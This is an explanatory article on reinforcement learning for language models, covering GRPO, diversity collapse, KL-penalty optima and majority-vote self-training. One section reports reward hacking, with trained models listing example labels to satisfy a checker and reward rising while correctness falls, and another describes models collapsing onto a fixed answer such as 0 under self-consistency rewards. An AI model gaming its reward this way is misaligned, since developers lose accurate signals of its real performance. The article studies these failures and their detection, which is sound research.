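# Rising training reward and collapsing diversity in reinforcement learning for AI models

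## What a training reward measures and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule rates each one, and the training procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It has brought notable gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. During reinforcement learning, developers commonly monitor the training reward, the average score of the model's outputs on its training problems.

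Training reward can rise while the range of what the model produces shrinks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on olympiad-level mathematics. Between training steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. The drop is small, but a developer who tracked only single-attempt accuracy would have missed it.

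Researchers call a large fall in the variety of a model's outputs "diversity collapse". The term covers quite different losses. A model may settle on one way of solving a problem where it once had several, stop solving some problems altogether, or write fluent reasoning that has little to do with the question. The arithmetic of a single training step shows how a rising reward can hide such losses.

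### One step of training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the policy is the resulting distribution over complete outputs for a given prompt.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that much of the later work on reasoning models uses. For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of complete outputs, called rollouts, from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and the experiment by Yue and colleagues used eight. Each rollout then receives a score, which in *DeepSeekMath* came from a reward model, a second network trained to judge solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that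 network with an automatic check, which typically returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

The size and direction of the update depend on the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than the rest of its group. For a group of $G$ rollouts with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

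If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in correct rollouts more probable and those in wrong rollouts less probable. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains another network of about the policy's size to estimate the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which avoids training a second network.

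When only the outcome is scored, the advantage applies to the whole rollout, so a pointless digression inside a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the decisive step. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute this credit assignment problem to sparse rewards, since the only score arrives with the last token. Some methods score each reasoning step instead, and *DeepSeekMath* reports better results that way.

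GRPO also clips the update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Clipping matters only when the trainer makes several updates from the same rollouts. An optional KL penalty limits change over the longer run. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the current policy with a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. A multiple of that divergence is then subtracted from the objective. *DeepSeekMath* set the multiple at 0.04. Yue and colleagues dropped the penalty to avoid constraining learning, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of errors in automatic checkers, notes that in practice training often uses little or no KL penalty.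 Without the penalty, no part of the training step compares the model with its starting distribution.

### Equal reward, unequal variety

Over many steps this procedure pushes up the expected score

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to that output and $R$ its score. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, write the same quantity as a sum over solution traces. Each term multiplies the probability of one output by the score of that output, and no term compares two outputs. When scores are 0 or 1, the sum for a prompt is simply the total probability of everything the checker accepts. A shift of probability from one accepted output to another leaves it unchanged.

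Suppose a problem has ten correct solution methods. A broad policy uses each method in 8% of its attempts and gets the remaining 20% wrong. A narrow policy uses one method in 80% of its attempts and also gets 20% wrong. Both have an average training reward of 0.8 on this problem, so sampling more attempts won't distinguish them by average reward.

A user who wants one right answer gets it from either policy four times in five, but the policies perform differently when the problem changes. Suppose only the seventh method works on a variant of the problem, and both policies keep choosing methods at the same rates as before. The broad policy then succeeds in 8% of attempts, which gives it a 93% chance of at least one success in 32. The narrow policy never succeeds unless its one method happens to be the seventh.

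The training reward is an average across problems, so it hides differences between them. A model that solves each of a hundred problems half the time has the same training reward, 0.5, as a model that always solves fifty of them and never solves the other fifty.

### Entropy, pass@k and the Vendi score

Policy entropy is the cheapest measure of variety, because the trainer already has the probabilities it requires. At position $t$ the entropy of the next-token distribution is

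$$H_t = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $a$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Policy entropy is the average of $H_t$ over the tokens of each response and then over responses, the definition in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 (in natural logarithms); a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Near zero, the model writes almost the same text every time. The weakness of the measure is that it uses only probabilities. As Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out, entropy takes no account of what the traces contain, so two phrasings of the same algebra count for as much as two different proofs.

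Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%, and one that it solves in 0.1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 23%. For a large $k$, the average pass@$k$ over a benchmark is called coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@$k$ distinguishes the two models with the reward of 0.5. At eight attempts per problem, the model that solves every problem half the time reaches 99.6%, while the other stays at 50%.

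Coverage depends on the sampling budget. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that $n$ samples rarely include a success on a question whose success rate is far below $1/n$, so a model that seems to have lost the ability to solve a problem may still solve it occasionally. To estimate coverage from $c$ correct answers among $n$ samples, Yue and colleagues use the unbiased estimate $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For two correct answers in ten samples and $k=5$, this gives 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the formula above gives 67%, and this shortcut underestimates coverage on average.

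On any one problem, however, pass@k depends only on $p$. The broad and narrow policies both have $p=0.8$ on the problem with ten methods, so their pass@k curves on it are identical. A loss of methods shows in pass@k only if the test set contains problems that need the missing methods.

The Vendi score addresses that gap. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of species. An evaluator picks a similarity function that returns 1 for identical outputs and 0 for outputs with nothing in common, applies it to every pair among $n$ samples, and arranges the results in a matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$, which measure how much of the sample lies along each independent direction of difference, are never negative and sum to one. The formula treats them as a probability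 distribution:

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

A sample of identical outputs scores 1, and a sample of $n$ entirely dissimilar outputs scores $n$. A sample with ninety copies of one output and ten copies of an unrelated output scores 1.38. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75.

Everything hangs on the similarity function. If similarity means using the same method, the narrow policy's correct solutions score 1. If it means sharing the same words, they may score a good deal higher, since one method admits many phrasings. Random text would also do very well, so the score needs a measure of quality beside it, as Friedman and Dieng advise. For reasoning tasks the natural remedy is to compute it over correct solutions only. For the two imagined policies, with similarity defined by method, the figures are these:

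| Measure | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pass@8 on the original problem | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Vendi score of the correct solutions | 10 | 1 |
| Pass@32 on the variant that needs the seventh method | 93% | 0% |

### Four kinds of variety

Outputs can differ in wording, in meaning, in the method of solution, and from one question to the next. A model can lose any of these kinds of diversity and keep the others, so a finding about "diversity" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers measured. Kirk and Mediratta compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). They measured diversity of form by counting distinct word sequences, diversity of content by comparing sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and diversity of logic by testing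 whether texts agree with or contradict one another.

Wu and colleagues found that after training, some RLVR models had less predictable word choices (higher average token entropy) but less varied final answers (lower answer entropy). *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

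On a problem with one right answer, uniform final answers are not in themselves a bad sign, because most of the variety among them consists of mistakes that training is supposed to remove. Different sound methods of reaching that answer may be worth keeping, but variety in method is harder to measure. An evaluator needs a way to recognise when two differently worded solutions use the same argument and when two similar-looking ones use different arguments.

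Variety across questions has to be measured separately from variety within one question. Kirk and Mediratta distinguish per-input diversity, among several outputs for one prompt, from cross-input diversity, among outputs for different prompts. A model might answer every geometry question with one of fifty stock paragraphs about drawing a diagram and labelling the angles. Repeated samples for a single question would look varied, but the text would suit any other geometry question equally well. This condition, in which reasoning varies from sample to sample but no longer depends on the input, is called template collapse. Researchers can measure input dependence as the mutual information between question and reasoning, which is how far knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A model may also give one fixed solution to each question, with almost no entropy, and still fit every solution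 closely to its question.

An evaluator therefore has four things to measure besides the training reward: accuracy on new problems, coverage, variety among correct solutions, and input dependence. "Reasoning health" is a convenient shorthand for the four together, but it is not an established quantity, and no agreed formula combines them into one number. Such a number would not be much use, because the components can move in opposite directions. In the run by Yue and colleagues, accuracy on held-out problems from the same source rose while coverage of those problems fell. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user will take one sample or several hundred.

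### Wrong scores and incomplete scores

A training reward can mislead in two ways, which call for different remedies. The better-known problem is that the score can be wrong. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, the result is reward hacking, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites an inductive reasoning task in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether a response labelled those examples correctly, and the trained models often listed the labels instead of giving a rule.

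Researchers were studying this problem before RLVR. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against an imperfect reward model and graded them with a larger one, used as a substitute for human judgement. The imperfect model's score kept rising even after the larger model's score had peaked and begun to fall. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain also depends on how much preference data was used to train the reward model. The gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller.

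Moya and colleagues describe the mechanism with a formula that also helps with understanding narrowing. Let $p$ be the probability that the checker accepts an output and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The reward is $p$, and true accuracy is $p(1-q)$. If acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the wrong share grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the reward rises by 20 points but accuracy drops from 45% to 35%. In their language-model experiment, reward did rise as correctness fell. They also prove that even a complete training record cannot reveal the accepted errors, because it would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Finding the errors requires outside labels, and in their experiments, auditing some of the accepted answers was enough to reverse the trend. Researchers disagree about how often RLVR makes hacking worse. *Wrong the Same Way* contrasts studies in which models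 merely inherit such habits from the base model with studies in which training amplifies them, and finds in its own experiments that the effect disappears when each prompt has its own copy of the model.

The other problem arises even when the checker makes no mistakes. The average score doesn't show how the correct answers are distributed. As with hacking, reward depends only on the total probability of accepted outputs, so it stays the same when probability shifts among ten sound methods, just as it does when probability shifts between sound answers and false ones that the checker accepts. This narrowing of methods is the main subject here, and the usual defences against hacking do little to prevent it. A stricter checker leaves the narrow policy's reward at 0.8. An auditor who re-marks the policy's answers one at a time will find every accepted answer correct, and can detect the loss of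 diversity only by comparing many outputs.

Both problems can occur in the same run, when a policy converges on a single trick that the checker accepts. Policy entropy cannot distinguish this from convergence on a single good method, because entropy is part of the training record and the proof by Moya and colleagues applies to everything in that record.

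## Why the reward objective does not ask for variety

A policy that maximizes the expected score can still give the same output every time. For a single prompt, the expected score is $\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)$, the average of the scores $R(y)$ weighted by the policy's probabilities $\pi(y)$. This average cannot exceed the highest score, so a policy that always produces one top-scoring output reaches the maximum under any scoring rule. If only one output has the highest score, that policy is the only optimum. If several outputs tie, any way of dividing probability among them is also optimal.

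The reward objective does not favor variety because the expected score is linear in the output probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from output A to output B changes the expected score by 1% of the difference between their scores, no matter how probable either output already is. Repeating a good answer therefore has no diminishing returns, and a second answer with the same score is worth no more than another copy of the first.

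### Binary rewards produce ties

With verifiable rewards, ties are normal because every accepted output scores 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy because the objective gives the same value to infinitely many distributions that produce only correct outputs.

One member of that set is a natural choice, and Dymetman calls it the filtered model. Take the base model, discard every output that the checker rejects, and rescale what remains. If the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives correct outputs a total probability of $A$, the filtered model gives each correct output the probability

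$$p_*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{A}$$

and gives wrong outputs none. Anyone can sample from it by drawing from the base model until the checker accepts. It is also the fully correct distribution closest to the base model, because every fully correct distribution $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_*) + \log\frac{1}{A}$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ is the filtered model. If the base model is right 10% of the time, the filtered model's divergence from it is log 10, or 2.3. A policy that always repeats one correct solution with a probability of 0.1% under the base model has a divergence of log 1000, or 6.9. Both have an expected reward of 1, so only a penalty on divergence can separate them.

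### The optimum with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective for one prompt is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ makes it one:

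$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Dymetman and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) both build on this standard result.

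The ratio between any two outputs at the optimum is easy to calculate, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

If the two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference model, at every value of $\beta$. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one method in 30% of attempts, by a second method in 3%, and fails in the other 67%. With a very weak penalty, the optimal policy almost never fails, but it uses the first method 91% of the time and the second 9%, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the reference model.

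When two responses earn different rewards, the optimal policy can strongly favor the higher-scoring one. A reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^2$, about 7.4, when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, when $\beta$ is 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, where a gap of only 0.1 produces a factor above $10^{43}$. This matters most when the score comes from a reward model, which might give one good essay 0.9 and another 0.7 because of a difference in tone. At a low $\beta$, the optimal policy would practically never write the second essay.

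When a rare answer has the higher reward, $\beta$ determines which answer is more likely at the optimum. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while another has a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when $\beta$ is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The higher-reward answer is more likely only when $\beta$ is below that value.

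For a binary reward, the penalty strength $\beta$ determines how often the optimal policy is right. The optimal policy multiplies the base model's odds of a correct output by $e^{1/\beta}$. Dymetman calculates that 90% accuracy requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. He suggests that developers choose a target accuracy and derive $\beta$ from it, since the same $\beta$ gives different accuracies for different base models.

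With binary rewards, the model at this optimum has a higher chance of success on every training problem than the reference model, so its pass@k is also higher for every $k$. The proportions among correct solutions stay the same, so the Vendi score of those solutions does too. If coverage of the training problems falls below the base model's level, the cause must be a missing penalty, unequal scores, a model that cannot represent the optimum, or updates that never reach it.

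### Narrow target or full support

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that correct optimisation produces diversity collapse. In their account, common settings specify a narrow target in two ways. A weak penalty combined with varied rewards concentrates the target on the highest-scoring answers. When correct answers earn equal rewards, a rare one stays as rare relative to a common one as it was in the reference model, and lowering $\beta$ does not change this.

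Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use similar mathematics to reach the opposite conclusion. They train two models against each other, where one generates faulty reasoning steps and the other tries to detect them. To guard against collapse, they add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both objectives. They prove that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the regularised optimum is unique and does the same.

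Both results are right, because they use different standards. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability. The other result proves only that the probability is nonzero, which is also true of every wrong answer. An output that is $10^{43}$ times less likely than its rival meets that standard, but no one will ever sample it. The two results are easier to reconcile in the wording of the conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which says that the target's mass "concentrates on a single high-reward region".

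When rewards are equal, though, "collapse" is a misleading word, because the target is only as lopsided as the reference model. An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the target is not the only cause of lost variety. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured, so some must have settled on 2. Under the formula, 1 would still be more likely at the optimum, so the runs that settled on 2 had not reached the target, and the way training moves probability must explain them.

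Their remedy changes the target. Among the sampled outputs that score above a threshold, the trainer picks the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor, $z$. Every other output $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so all good outputs become equally likely at the optimum. This equality holds between individual texts, so a solution method that can be written in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of one that can be written in only one way. In the number task, many runs with the bonus produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the required format. Results on open-ended chat questions were less clear. One version of the training method averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, against 3.96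 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model, but its score on a measure based on sentence meaning was no higher than GRPO's and lower than the untrained model's.

### When the model cannot represent the target

The usual KL penalty is the "reverse" divergence, which averages over the policy's own outputs. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that minimising it reduces diversity by driving a policy towards a few high-probability regions of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds only for a restricted family of distributions, since a sufficiently flexible model can match the whole target under either direction of the divergence. The disagreement is therefore about whether a language model is flexible enough, and Dymetman argues that it often isn't.

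A model that writes token by token can easily repeat one correct solution, since it only needs to make the right next token likely at each step. Reproducing the filtered model is much harder because each early choice must account for how many correct endings it leaves open. Theorists have proved that for some simple checkers, no token-by-token model can do this. If the model cannot match this ideal target, the objective ranks the policies the model can represent, and at a low $\beta$ it ranks them almost entirely by accuracy.

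Dymetman illustrates the ranking with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. A calculation from his figures shows that the second policy scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because the five-point gain in accuracy then outweighs the loss of nearly all the variety.

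He then trains a model small enough for exact calculation. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the checker accepts a sequence if the first and last tokens match, which nine of the 27 sequences satisfy. The model chooses its last token by looking only at the middle one, so it cannot check the match directly. It can still be right by repeating one token throughout. The penalty strength determines how far it retreats into that trick:

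| $\beta$ | Where the trained model puts its probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% on 000, the rest over about 18 other sequences |
| 0.2 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 0.1 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% on 000 |

The filtered model gives about half its probability to the six correct sequences that the trained model abandons. Dymetman notes that the same small model can get much closer to the filtered model if it minimises the divergence in the other direction, which averages over the filtered model's outputs. But that version is right only 39% of the time, hardly better than the untrained model's 35%. In this example, the model is too limited to be both varied and accurate, and a user might reasonably prefer the narrow policy.

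Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, and it is unclear how closely the toy model resembles one with billions of parameters. When he let the last token depend on both earlier ones, training at a low $\beta$ still collapsed, even though the model could now represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a solution found at a moderate $\beta$ reduced the collapse considerably, which suggests that the path training takes is a separate cause.

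### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger charge. In their view expected reward does more than tolerate collapse: maximising it causes collapse. They analyse a learner that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. Each outcome has an adjustable number, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the learner follows the gradient of expected reward exactly, the ratio between outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

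$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage. The probability appears as a multiplier because an outcome contributes to the gradient in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the rest of the answers are wrong. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4, but the common one gets twice the push, so its lead grows. A bigger lead then brings a still bigger push.

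The mechanism is real, but Sinha and colleagues overstate it by calling the collapse "inevitable". The drift among equally correct answers is proportional to the remaining share of wrong answers, so it slows as accuracy approaches 100%. The drift also depends on the update rule, since a learner that changed each logit by the advantage alone, without the multiplier, would increase the same objective without changing the ratio between equally rewarded outcomes. The theorem therefore describes one way of maximising expected reward, and the optima all have the same expected reward.

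The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its probability. This cancels the probability multiplier, so under the same idealised learning the stationary point gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. In practice, the trainer estimates the probability from the outcome's frequency in the group of rollouts. For example, in a group of eight, six rollouts might reach one correct outcome and two might reach another. In ordinary GRPO, all eight rewards are equal, so the group provides no learning signal. After scaling, the common outcome has a reward of 1.33 and the rare one has 4, which gives advantages of −0.58 and +1.73, so training pushes down the common answer even though it is correct.

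Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which many hypotheses fit the observations and the complete list is known. They compared it with GRPO and with FlowRL, another method designed to match the distribution of rewards, and measured the share of valid hypotheses that each trained model produced:

| HypoSpace task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
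| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, though results on the causal task depended somewhat on settings. Recovery rose from 17.6% with groups of four to 43.9% with groups of 16, then fell to 25.6% with groups of 32 under the same limit on the scaling. In a simpler grid world, 35 paths led to one goal and seven to another with the same reward. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up at the first goal almost every time, while the scaled version kept visiting both.

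The results on designing drug molecules need more caution. On one task, Sinha and colleagues' baseline, REINVENT, found one molecule above the reward threshold of 0.80, while inverse scaling found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues report 5,433 for REINVENT on a task of the same name at the same threshold. Their REINVENT found its first hundred molecules in 1,427 evaluations, while Sinha and colleagues' version had not found a hundred after 5,000, so running fewer evaluations does not explain the difference. On the other task, where Sinha and colleagues' baseline worked, inverse scaling raised the count from 5,695 to 7,371.

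The method also depends on what counts as an outcome. A mathematics problem usually has one right final answer, so if the outcome is defined as that answer, every correct rollout is scaled by the same factor. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor and makes the update identical to the ordinary one. Preserving different solution methods would require a way to recognise them. Sinha and colleagues observe that even in the grid world their policy used only a few of the available paths to each goal.

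### Rewarding agreement

Some rewards actively favour uniform answers, rather than just being indifferent to variety. Reference answers are expensive, so researchers have tried letting a model supply its own. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The trainer samples several solutions to each problem, treats the most common final answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that matches it. Researchers hope the majority is right more often than a single attempt.

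In a large group, the average reward on a problem is roughly the probability of the model's most likely answer. It reaches 1 only when the model always gives the same answer, so any variety in final answers now lowers it. The answer needn't be correct or even related to the question. A model that answers 0 to everything gets the maximum reward on every problem. Once all the rollouts in a group agree, their advantages are zero, and GRPO has no signal to move the model away from that answer.

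*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. If this happened separately on each problem, the model would end up with the accuracy of its original majority vote, which is often higher than its initial accuracy. But the model uses the same parameters for every problem, and it can satisfy the reward on all of them by always giving the same answer.

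In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed both stages. They trained three open models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. Majority voting brought early gains, and the best checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% over nine benchmarks, up from 29.5% before training and close to the 43.9% it reached with true answers. As training continued, accuracy dropped sharply and the number of different final answers per batch shrank, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches. After ten passes through the data, agreement was high and accuracy was close to zero. Training with true answers stayed stable. The overall KL divergence from the starting model was low even in the collapsed runs, so monitoring it would have given little warning.

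The same researchers also trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy barely changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%, but its pass@16 fell from 23.3% to 6.7%. The trained model solved two problems on every attempt and never solved the other 28.

The damage may be confined to the last few tokens. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two outputs from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other derives the correct top speed of a wheel, but both give 0 as the final answer and receive a reward of 1. Ye and colleagues measured the same pattern and found that the probabilities of answer tokens shifted much faster than those of reasoning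 tokens. When they used the vote to compute the reward but excluded the answer tokens from the update, training remained stable and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3%. Giving those tokens a quarter of their normal weight also kept training stable, but at three quarters the model collapsed quickly.

Other teams have reported similar failures. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline under majority voting in three Qwen models and proposes checking agreement between a question and a rephrased version of it. This kept training stable in the paper's own experiments, but in the longer runs by Ye and colleagues the method drifted into high-entropy, uncertain output. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) replaced the vote with a penalty on length or uncertainty, either of which a model can reduce without solving anything. They trained four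 models without a KL penalty, and most runs improved for a while and then collapsed. Under the length penalty, Qwen3-8B rose from 1.3% to 42.9% on competition problems, largely because more of its answers finished within the 4,096-token limit. Stronger models generally lasted longer before collapsing.

Whether such training can replace true answers is still unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain when it can and notes that some reported gains may come from contaminated test data. The early improvements help only a developer who knows when to stop training. Both Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues chose their best checkpoints by accuracy on problems with known answers.

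## How each training update concentrates probability

Sinha and colleagues showed why a common correct answer becomes more likely relative to a rare one. An example with three answers shows that a single update can even make the rare answer less likely.

### One update on three answers

Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and only the first two are correct. The expected reward is 0.7. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.3 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.7 (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). The exact policy gradient for each logit is the answer's probability times its advantage, and a step of size 1 adds that amount to the logit:

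| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 0.600 | +0.3 | +0.18 | 0.675 |
| Rare and correct | 0.100 | +0.3 | +0.03 | 0.097 |
| Wrong | 0.300 | −0.7 | −0.21 | 0.228 |

Expected reward rises from 0.70 to 0.77 and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.83. The softmax function multiplies each probability by the exponential of its logit change, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rare correct answer's logit rises, but the answer still loses probability because its multiplier, 1.030, is below the average of 1.065.

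The next update starts from probabilities of 0.675 and 0.097, so the common answer gets seven times the push of the rare one instead of six. If training continues in small steps until the model is right 99% of the time, the common answer has a probability of about 96% and the rare one about 3%. Removing wrong answers but keeping the original six-to-one ratio, as the filtered model does, would have left them at about 85% and 14%.

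Real trainers estimate the gradient from a few rollouts, which makes the loop harder to escape. If the rare answer has a 10% probability, there is a 43% chance that a group of eight rollouts doesn't include it. Its logit then doesn't change, and if the group contains both common and wrong answers, the common answer's logit rises. Once the rare answer's probability falls to 3%, the chance of missing it is 78%.

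### When entropy falls and when it rises

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a general rule for the change in entropy from one update to the next:

$$H(\pi_{k+1}) - H(\pi_k) \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a \sim \pi_k}\big(\log \pi_k(a),\; z_{k+1}(a) - z_k(a)\big)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ updates and $z_k(a)$ is the logit of action $a$, which can be a single token or a whole response. When more likely actions tend to get larger logit increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the three-answer example, the covariance is 0.057, so the rule predicts that entropy will fall by 0.057. It actually falls by 0.069, because the rule is a first-order approximation and a step of size 1 is large enough to make the error noticeable.

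The derivation also assumes that each action in each context has its own logit, which an update can change without affecting any other. Language models instead use the same parameters in every context, so making a token more likely in one context also changes probabilities in others.

Entropy can rise during successful training. If the three probabilities are the same as before, but the answer at 0.6 is wrong and the other two are right, the same kind of step moves the probabilities to about 0.50, 0.11 and 0.38. Expected reward rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and entropy from 0.90 to 0.96. So the usual fall in entropy depends on the model's most probable answers being mostly right, which tends to be true of a well-pretrained model. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was large early on, when entropy was falling fastest, then levelled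 off at a lower value. It was also higher on easy problems than on hard ones.

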